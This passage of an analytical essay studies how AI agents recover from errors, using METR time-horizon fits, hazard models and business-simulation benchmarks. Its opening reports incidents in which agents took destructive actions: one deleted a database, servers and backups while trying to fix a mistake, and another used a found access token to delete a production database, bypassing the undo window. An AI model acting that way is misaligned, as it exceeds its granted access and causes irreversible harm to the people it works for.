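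The command removed the database, the network, the servers and all the automatic backups that Grigorev could see. The original mistake had created only unwanted duplicates, but the attempt to repair it destroyed the platform. So recovery can add to the hazard, particularly when the agent has permission to delete things and misunderstands what it is deleting.

The data survived because Amazon's cloud service, AWS, had a backup that neither the agent nor Grigorev knew about. Grigorev could not see the backup, but AWS found it and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) also reported that AWS support helped restore the data. The largest table Grigorev mentions had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev rebuilt the rest of the system with Terraform.

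Grigorev has since added backups that Terraform does not manage, and a nightly test that restores one and checks that it works. He no longer lets agents on the project run Terraform commands. These measures take time and money now and help only after another failure. Grigorev accepts the blame for the incident. He had also rejected Claude's advice to keep the new project separate from the old one, because combining them would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

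A similar case at the hosting company Railway shows that the outcome of an agent's error can depend on the service it uses. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that an agent found an access token on a customer's computer and used it to delete a production database. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the agent sent its request directly to Railway's servers, which deleted the data immediately. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the customer began rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails before Railway recovered the data.

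We can't estimate from these two incidents how often agents cause such damage, because nobody counted the agents that had similar access and deleted nothing. We also don't know how often people make the same mistake with the same tools. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests, so if an agent repeats the error, its owner will have two days to undo it.

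## What success rates on longer tasks say about recovery

Several researchers have tried to infer how well agents recover from errors by looking at success rates, which are easy to collect, because step-by-step records of errors take a lot of work to make. They reason that if an agent repairs its mistakes and learns about its task, its hazard should fall as it works. Its success rate would then decline more slowly with task length than a constant hazard implies.

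### How METR draws a time-horizon curve

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. For most tasks, it hires skilled professionals, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can score. METR then launches six independent runs of the agent on each task. The last step, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is to fit a logistic curve that predicts success from human time:

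S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks that take a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply the curve falls. If h is one hour and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent spends on it. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people. METR doesn't check whether an agent's work is right halfway through a four-hour task. The curve compares different tasks, so we can read it as a survival curve only if a two-hour task resembles the first half of a four-hour task. Zhao calls this the *prefix assumption* in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.

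### Ord's half-life model

In May 2025, Ord proposed that an agent has the same small chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Under this model, the agent's success rate is 2^(−t/T), where t is the time a person would need and T is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. T works like a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

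This model also predicts the horizon at other success rates. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of completing all three, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (more precisely, ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The 99% horizon would be 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or 51 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

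Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates declined more slowly, from about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half to more than 20% at 12 hours. A constant hazard would give 0.4% at 12 hours (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours). Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the human curve might fall slowly because it combines people of different ability.

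However, a constant hazard is weak evidence that an agent recovers poorly. In the three-state model of Wang and colleagues, an agent that repairs 91% of its errors in time has a hazard that settles at 0.26% per step within about ten steps, so its success rate halves roughly every 270 steps. An agent that never recovers but makes fatal errors at a constant rate of 0.26% per step would have almost the same success curve. In this model, recovery lowers the hazard throughout the run but does not make it decline over time.

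### Hamilton's fits and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over time:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s sets how long runs last. The shape κ determines whether the hazard falls (κ below 1), stays constant (κ = 1) or rises (κ above 1). Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model and for people, with values of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. The next table shows what these shapes imply when the 50% horizon is one hour.

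| Human time for the task | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower shape parameter raises the success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. Newer and larger models had a much lower hazard overall, but Hamilton found no sign that their shape parameter was getting closer to the human value. By February, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar scale parameter to people but still had a higher shape parameter, which Hamilton took as a sign that people correct errors better.

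In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with two parameters always fits at least as well as its one-parameter version.

The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve each fit better for seven of the language models Hamilton tested. The curves nearly agree in the middle of the data but disagree at the ends. Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. For someone who needs an agent to be right 99% of the time, the choice of curve therefore matters more than several doublings of the horizon. METR does not report 99% horizons, since measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

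Even if the hazard did fall during a task, recovery might not be the cause. Hamilton suggests that someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. If the main danger is misunderstanding the task at the start, the hazard would fall even if nobody repaired a mistake.

### A falling curve from constant hazards

Ord mentioned another difficulty in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human time, and averaging over tasks that differ in this way produces a success curve that falls more slowly than an exponential. Zhao worked out the extent of this problem in November 2026.

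Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a hazard of 0.2% per minute of human time, and half are hard, with a hazard of 2%. The hazard stays constant within each task. The last column shows the hazard someone would infer from the overall success rate.

| Human time for the task | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Success overall | Apparent hazard per minute |
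|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 82% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 60 minutes | 89% | 30% | 59% | 0.65% |
| 120 minutes | 79% | 9% | 44% | 0.38% |
| 240 minutes | 62% | 0.8% | 31% | 0.22% |

The agent in this example recovers no better late in a task than at the start. Its apparent hazard still falls by almost four-fifths because it has already failed most of the hard tasks, and nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones. A Weibull curve through the first and last rows has a shape parameter of 0.75, in the middle of Hamilton's range for leading models.

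Zhao proves that any logistic time-horizon curve with β of 1 or less could come from such a mixture of constant hazards. It could equally come from tasks with rising hazards, given a suitable spread of difficulty. β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same curve. The human curve also mixes people as well as tasks, so its lower shape is poor evidence that people correct errors better.

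The averaged curve can still be the right one for the implicit discount, because an agent that cannot tell whether its task is easy or hard faces an uncertain hazard, like the agent in the first section. In this example, an agent that has worked for two hours without failing should be 90% confident that its task is easy. It should then give more weight to distant payoffs than it did at the start, even though its actual chance of failing in the next minute hasn't changed.

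### What repeated runs add

Running the agent more than once on the same task can help separate the explanations. In the example, two runs of a 120-minute task both succeed 62% of the time if the task is easy and 0.8% of the time if it is hard. The average is 31%, the same as the success rate of a single run of a 240-minute task. With a constant hazard, these rates match for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, because two 120-minute runs have to get through as many risky minutes as one 240-minute run.

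If the hazard falls within tasks, an agent that reaches the second half of a four-hour task is less likely to fail there than it was in the first half. One run at double the length is then more likely to succeed than two runs at the original length are to both succeed. A single task with the same chance of success as the two runs together must therefore be more than twice the original length. If the hazard rises, that task is less than twice the original length. For a Weibull hazard with shape k within each task, the ratio of the single task's length to the original length is 2^(1/k).

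Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's results, one with 170 tasks and one with 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The table shows some of Zhao's estimates, converted into ratios of lengths. These estimates use only pairs of runs from batches that METR started at different times.

| Model | Tasks in release | Ratio of lengths | 95% interval |
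|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 170 | 1.23 | 1.09–1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 1.35 | 1.12–1.73 |
| GPT-5 | 228 | 1.36 | 1.17–1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 228 | 1.43 | 1.21–1.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | 1.48 | 1.21–2.07 |

Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, since no model's interval lay entirely above 2 in any of the main analyses. Some of the strongest models showed signs that the hazard rises. In the smaller release, the intervals lay entirely below 2 for all five models with a horizon of at least 100 minutes. In the larger release, this was true of three of the five models with enough runs from different batches.

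A rising hazard would make sense if errors compound, for example through the self-conditioning seen in the running-sum task. It would be evidence against the idea that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but not evidence against recovery, because in the three-state model the hazard rises at first even for an agent that recovers well.

### What the reanalysis rests on

The ratios are low because repeated runs of the same task agree so often (see the earlier section on repeated attempts). If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the ratio would be 1, so anything else that makes runs agree looks like a rising hazard. Comparing runs from different batches removes the effect of faults shared within a batch, but causes that affect every batch remain. Zhao calculates that the leftover correlation alone could bring any of the leading models back to a constant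 hazard only if it were large, at least about 0.26.

The method also assumes that the mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to doubt that the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI so evenly. They estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI and found almost no increase between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, although difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A plausible explanation is that the 30-minute tasks in this collection are not much harder for AI systems than the 2-minute ones. It is less plausible that agents almost never fail between the second and the thirtieth minute of a task and then start failing again, as a survival reading would imply.

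The human times are often estimates. In the larger release, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. On the full collection, nine of the ten leading models had an interval entirely below 2. None of the ten did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed against the clock, and neither did any of the six models that Zhao could test on tasks with estimated times only. Fewer tasks mean wider intervals, but the median ratio across all eligible models was also higher on the timed tasks (1.72) and the estimated ones (1.97) than on the full collection (1.58). Combining the two kinds of task may therefore have created some of the apparent rise.

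Random errors in the human times would have the opposite effect. They flatten the time-horizon curve, which makes the hazard appear to fall, and raise the ratio of lengths. An exploratory correction for these errors moved the estimates for every leading model further from a constant hazard, although Zhao warns that it may overcorrect.

METR's data also provide no test of the prefix assumption, because each task has only one length. Without that assumption, a ratio below 2 shows only that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. For example, a two-day software project may involve design decisions that no two-hour task contains. Its success rate could then be very low even if the agent's chance of failing stayed constant throughout each project.

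### Why a longer horizon does not measure recovery

Horizons have grown quickly since Ord's first analysis. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and explained that METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

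The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated earlier results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but none of the variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Separately, METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

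If the hazard is constant, a horizon of 27 hours means a failure rate of about 0.04% per minute of human time, compared with 1.2% for a horizon of one hour. If an early action pays off after an hour's worth of human work, the agent's chance of getting that far without failing would then be 97%, up from 50%. Early actions become just as valuable whether this gain comes from fewer errors or from better recovery, so we can't tell from the horizon how much recovery contributed.

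The three-state model shows why. The table starts with an agent that makes an error on 3% of clean steps and has a 10% chance of recovering at each contaminated step. As before, contamination has a 5% chance of becoming fatal at each step. One improved version makes half as many errors, and the other recovers more often.

| | Error rate | Recovery chance per step | 50% horizon, in steps | 80% horizon, in steps |
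|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 3% | 10% | 85 | 31 |
| Fewer errors | 1.5% | 10% | 154 | 54 |
| Better recovery | 3% | 25% | 153 | 51 |

Either change nearly doubles the 50% horizon. The 80% horizons differ by only three steps, far less than METR could detect. An evaluator who saw only the success rates could not tell which version was which.

A model can also extend its horizon by taking fewer steps, even if its error rate and recovery rate per step stay the same. METR notes that agents often need fewer actions than people, because they can write a piece of code in one go where a person would build it up gradually. A model that finishes the same project in half as many steps has half as many chances to fail. METR also chooses a scaffold for each model and adjusts it before testing, so part of a gain in horizon may come from the software around the model.

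To separate these causes, researchers need labels for each error and its repair, like those Duan and colleagues made for desktop agents. METR's published success rates don't include such labels.

### The same task at several lengths

Zhao proposes an experiment that would answer more of the question. Researchers would give agents *nested prefixes* of the same task, meaning its first part, a longer part that includes the first, and so on up to the whole task. They would run each prefix repeatedly and insert errors into some runs.

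For example, the researchers could give the agent three versions of a task on the billing program from the first section. Adding yearly prices might take a human one hour, adding an invoice page as well might take two, and also adding the reminder email and the sales report might take four. All three versions belong to one project, so a change in success rate between lengths could not come from switching to an unrelated, harder task. The last part of the project might still be harder than the first, so the researchers would need to use many projects or vary the order of the parts.

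Inserting errors would separate recovery from self-conditioning. One group of runs would continue from correct work at the one-hour mark. A second would continue from the same point, but with the price in cents instead of dollars. A third would have the wrong price in the conversation but a corrected program. It would also have a note about the correction, because agents do worse when their history and their files disagree. If the third group made more new mistakes than the first, the error in the history would be causing harm even though the program had been fixed. The share of runs in the second group that ended with a correct bill would measure recovery directly, because every run would start with the error and a newer model could not do better merely by avoiding it.

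## Whether agents in business simulations invest early

Recovery can make early investment more valuable, but agents may not invest more in response. Business simulations are a good place to check, because the agent runs a company over months of simulated time and has to spend money before it earns any. In several of these simulations, the company goes bankrupt if its cash runs out, so early spending is risky.

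### A startup with 500 days to repay its costs

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of a fictional software company with $1 million in cash, no customers and 500 days to operate. An agent can pay for product development, advertising, market research and server capacity at any time, but the benefits come later because customers pay monthly and research projects take days or weeks. The agent also has to use sales data and complaints to infer what its customers want. The score is the cash left at the end, and the run stops if cash falls below zero.

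In this simulation, investing early means spending on growth before customers have paid for it. In the most successful run, Claude Fable 5 invested heavily at the start. The company's cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and then grew to $12.6 million by the end. The table shows results for some of the 16 models, each of which ran the company three times.

| Model | Bankruptcies in three runs | Average days survived | Final cash, best run |
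|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 462 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 294 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 378 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | 500 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 500 | $75,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 500 | $44,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 36 | Bankrupt |

The three models that made a profit each went bankrupt at least once, while the three that never went bankrupt lost most of their money. Early spending uses up the cash that protects a company from bankruptcy, so investment and survival affect each other. The result therefore doesn't mean that a better chance of survival discourages investment.

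For a model able to follow Fable 5's strategy, the risk of bankruptcy was probably too small to justify avoiding early investment. GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs lasted 882 days in total and included two bankruptcies, a rate of about 0.23% per day. At that rate, a company that reaches day 30 has a 34% chance of reaching day 500. Even if Fable 5's whole gain of $12 million after day 30 had arrived on the last day, its expected value would have been about $4 million, or eleven times the fall in cash over the first 30 days. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the hazard, and later spending contributed to the gain.

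Many models were poor at forecasting their cash. Chen and colleagues asked the agents each week to predict their cash four weeks ahead. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. Fable 5 also spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular groups of customers, while Grok 4.20 spent 11%. Competitors copy these improvements more slowly, so the weaker models were investing badly, whether or not they were investing too little. Final cash may not reflect early investment. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million partway through a run, but its best completed run ended with $33,000.

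Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have been too cautious. In its notes, it repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash. Its best run ended with $71,000. Opus 4.8 explored more widely at first but became passive once it had built up some cash.

A simple program with fixed rules beat every model, finishing with $15.8 million. It spent about $6,000 a day from the start on developing the product for one group of customers, added $750 a day of advertising from day 20, and stopped both if cash fell to $100,000. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because Chen and colleagues chose it as the best of 24 versions after trying them all in the same simulated market, and it was written with knowledge of which advertising channel worked best. Its success still shows that a company could spend heavily from the first day and survive.

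### Changes to the deadline, the competition and the scaffold

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents about the new deadline. An agent that plans ahead should then be more selective about what it buys at the start, because it has less time to earn back its costs. None of the models they tested finished with more than its original $1 million. Some agents may have invested as though they had 500 days, and others may have bought the wrong things, but the cash balances alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

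In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the company against weaker competitors or none. Removing the competitor made the task much easier and probably made bankruptcy less likely, but it also raised the return on product development because no rival was catching up. If Sonnet 4.6 had spent more on development without a competitor, we couldn't have told whether the lower risk or the higher return was the reason.

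A change of scaffold can also alter how an agent runs a company, even when the risk from outside stays the same. Most of the tests used a minimal scaffold that cleared the agent's history at the start of each simulated week, leaving only its instructions and a notes file it could edit. When Chen and colleagues moved Fable 5 to Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol to Codex, both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and earned less, although the market and the bankruptcy rule were unchanged. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause was the instructions in these scaffolds, which are designed for programming.

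A scaffold can also affect whether an agent can use what it learned early. *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had agents run a vending business for a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro did most of its product research and price-setting at the start, then settled into routine restocking. The agents could see only their last 128 steps, about a month at the maximum of four actions a day. When the researchers added a memory of past episodes, Gemini 3 Pro's average final worth rose from about $11,300 to $18,900. Other kinds of memory helped less, and one made the same model worse at a different task. This kind of memory makes early research more valuable by preserving its results, much as a checkpoint can preserve a tool.

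### Newer models in a coffee market

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since the startup tests. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) tested some of them in a simulated market with two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers. The model under test started with $7,000 and ran one roaster for 90 days, while copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. A firm went bankrupt if its cash fell below zero.

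Each roaster could make one obvious early investment, a permanent increase in its roasting capacity. The full cost counted against profit on the day of purchase. The upgrade paid off only if the agent bought it early and could sell the extra coffee.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 on average and GPT-6 Astra $14,369, compared with $5,577 for Claude Opus 5.5. A program with fixed rules earned $3,163, and five of the eight models beat it. Sugiura and colleagues attribute the leaders' success to higher selling prices and, for Sonnet 5.5, much cheaper supplies. These results show that recent models can run a small business profitably, but profit is a poor measure of investment here because a roaster that bargains well can earn more than its rival without buying the upgrade.

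### Raising money before the company needs it

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested an early action that protects a company instead of expanding it. Agents managed the finances of a lending company for 132 simulated months, starting with $15 million. Each month an agent could take only one action. It could close the books to get an accurate picture of the company's finances, ask for new funding, or do nothing. New funding took one to six months to arrive, so an agent had to request it before cash ran short.

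The table compares two experienced finance professionals with the most successful model and with GPT-5.4.

| | Finance professionals | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that survived all 132 months | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Months spent closing the books | 94.3% | 28.1% | 0.6% |
| Months spent requesting funding | 3.4% | 13.5% | 0.3% |
| Average funding raised | $207 million | $92 million | $2 million |

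The professionals built up a large cash reserve in the first 20 months, which helped them survive a downturn. Most of the failed runs ended during that downturn, between about months 40 and 60. Han and colleagues report that 16% of the models' runs survived to the end. That figure matches the average for ten of the eleven models, leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which survived half of its runs. The average for all eleven is about 19%.

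GPT-5.4's reasoning shows why it invested so little. In the first month, it correctly worked out that new loans were draining the company's cash and that survival depended on slowing growth or raising money soon. It then ran a forecast without changing the default assumptions, saw cash rising, and dropped its concern. It checked nothing in 15 of the next 26 months. In month 27, with cash already falling, it saw "no survival risk" and again did nothing. In an average run, the company lasted 43 months.

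The much larger Qwen3.5-397B failed differently. It kept making forecasts but never closed the books to check them, and it didn't ask for enough money until the company had almost run out. Both models underestimated the danger and therefore the need for a reserve, so neither was avoiding investment because the future seemed too risky.

Raising a cash reserve lowers the company's risk of failure, so a sensible agent might raise less money early on if better recovery made the company safer. A count of costly early actions should therefore separate those that reduce the hazard from those that bring a return only if the agent survives.

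### Low investment without a risk of bankruptcy

Some simulations run for a fixed number of turns and do not remove players who do badly. If agents invest too little in these simulations, the reason can't be a real risk of early failure.

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) adapts the board game *Sidereal Confluence*. Players trade resources, use them to produce other resources, and bid for colonies and technologies that increase production for the rest of the game. A strong player buys these assets early and turns the added production into points near the end.

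Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose choices looked reasonable on each turn. It saved resources and kept a balanced stock, but it didn't acquire productive assets early and had little capacity to score points at the end. Poor planning is the most likely explanation. They offer this as an illustration and don't report how often it happened. The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are also much less capable than current ones.

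The agents also sometimes seemed to misread the game's values. GPT-4o-mini traded three units of industry, with a listed value of 3, for a single ship with a listed value of 1. Feng and colleagues count this as an error. However, players use ships to bid for colonies and technologies, so giving up extra value for one early in the game could be a good investment, depending on what the agent later won with it.

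*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) studied a simulated online job market. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bid for jobs or trained. An agent that trained earned nothing that round but closed a tenth of the gap between its current skill and the maximum.

| Model | Rounds spent training | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9% | $727 |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | $703 |
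| Qwen3-235B | 10.9% | $587 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | $494 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | $212 |

The two models that earned the most trained very little, so training little was not necessarily a mistake. Clients paid a fixed fee regardless of the quality of the work, and agents could improve while doing jobs. GPT-OSS-120B won most of the work it bid for by charging little. Llama 4 Maverick never trained, but it also did not bid consistently.

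Agents responded to incentives by training more when pay depended on quality, and less when they could see the prices of winning bids and undercut them. These responses varied with how the market tracked reputation. Agents also trained more in simulated recessions, when there were few jobs and most of the pay disappeared. GPT-5 agents in a simple ReAct loop raised their training rate from 2.3% to 14.0% of rounds. With a prompt that told them to consider their own skills, their rivals and their long-term plans, the rate rose from 8.9% to 25.3%.

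The recession made training cheaper, because an agent that trained gave up less income, but it did not change the chance that the agent would still be in the market to benefit. The result shows that a language model can adjust its investment to an obvious change in cost, which is easier than responding to a change in its own failure rate. The longer prompt also nearly quadrupled training in normal times, with the same model and no change in risk. If engineers add recovery features and rewrite the prompt at the same time, an increase in investment may come entirely from the prompt.

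### Choosing between sooner and later money

Another way to study investment is to ask a model whether it would prefer a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave small language models a questionnaire that psychologists use with people. The answers yield a daily rate k for hyperbolic discounting, the 1/(1 + kt) curve from the first section. The models' rates were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, $100 received in 100 days would be worth about $43 today to a person and $67 or more to the models.

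These models seem patient, but their answers depended on the setting. Reasoning before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave Qwen3-4B a deadline and a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could pay out in time, but the model still chose the larger reward about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and raising the later reward to $500,000 made almost no difference.

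Larger models did much better on this test. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose an option that met the deadline at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that failed with longer deadlines.

A model's stated choices between sooner and later payments are weak evidence of what it will do in a task, even when those choices are consistent. The questionnaire supplies the amounts and dates, but an agent running a company has to identify a possible investment, estimate its return, and later use what it bought. The questions also leave out the chance of failure, and a patient model may decline to build a tool because it predicts that the run will crash. Instructions that recommend planning ahead may also lead an impatient model to build the tool.

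A model may also contain information about time that has little effect on its choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues read Qwen3-4B's preference most accurately from its 26th layer but changed its choices most effectively by altering activity several layers earlier. Finding a representation of risk or delay inside a model therefore would not by itself show that the representation guides the model's investments.

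### An experiment that varies risk and restore points

None of the experiments described above varied the chance that a run ends or the availability of restore points and then measured early investment, so they can't show whether agents invest more when recovery improves. To find out, researchers would need to set the risk themselves instead of letting it depend on how well the agent runs its company.

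Suppose one model runs the online shop from the earlier break-even examples for up to 200 steps. At each step, the shop may crash at random, regardless of what the agent does. The agent can buy software that raises profit by $10 per step, but only at the start. Researchers would vary the software's price between runs to find the highest price at which the model usually buys it.

They would also vary what happens after a crash. In some runs the crash would be final, and in others the shop would reopen immediately, with or without the software. The table shows the most an agent should pay to maximise its average profit.

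| After a crash | 2% chance of a crash per step | 0.2% chance of a crash per step |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends | $480 | $1,650 |
| The shop reopens without the software | $480 | $1,650 |
| The shop reopens with the software | $2,000 | $2,000 |

A model that paid close to $2,000 when crashes wipe the software would be responding to the shop's survival but overlooking that it would lose its investment. If it always paid the same price, it would not be responding to recovery. The purchase happens at the first step, so longer runs could not increase the measured investment just by giving the agent more time to spend.

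The researchers would need to compare agents that are told the risk with agents that have only experienced it. One group would read the crash rate and the restore rules in its instructions. The other would get no such information but would first be trained by reinforcement learning in shops with a single crash rate and no restores. The researchers would then test the trained agents at both crash rates, with and without restores. If agents trained with frequent crashes still refused the software when restores were available, they would be following a habit that no longer suited their situation.

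To help explain any under-investment, the researchers could ask the agent how often the shop crashes, what a restore preserves and how much the software is worth. They should ask in a separate copy of each run, because the questions could prompt the agent to think about investment. An agent that answers either of the first two questions wrong has misread the rules. One that knows the rules but miscalculates the software's value has a planning problem. One that calculates the value correctly and still turns down a good price isn't acting on its own reasoning.

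The model, the tools and the rest of the prompt should stay the same, since a different scaffold can itself change an agent's behavior. The experiment should also include a purchase that pays off before the next possible crash. If a lower crash rate made agents spend more on that purchase too, they would be spending more freely in general rather than responding to the longer life of their investments.

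The experiment would need about 93 runs per condition, far more than three, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in purchases from 50% to 70% of runs. Researchers could then repeat the test in the 500-day startup, where agents have to find good investments for themselves. For agents that know the rules from their instructions, researchers could stop each run after 30 days, because only the early spending matters for the test. Fable 5's best run in the startup cost $265 in model use. At that rate, if costs were spread evenly over the run, six groups of 93 shortened runs would cost about $9,000.
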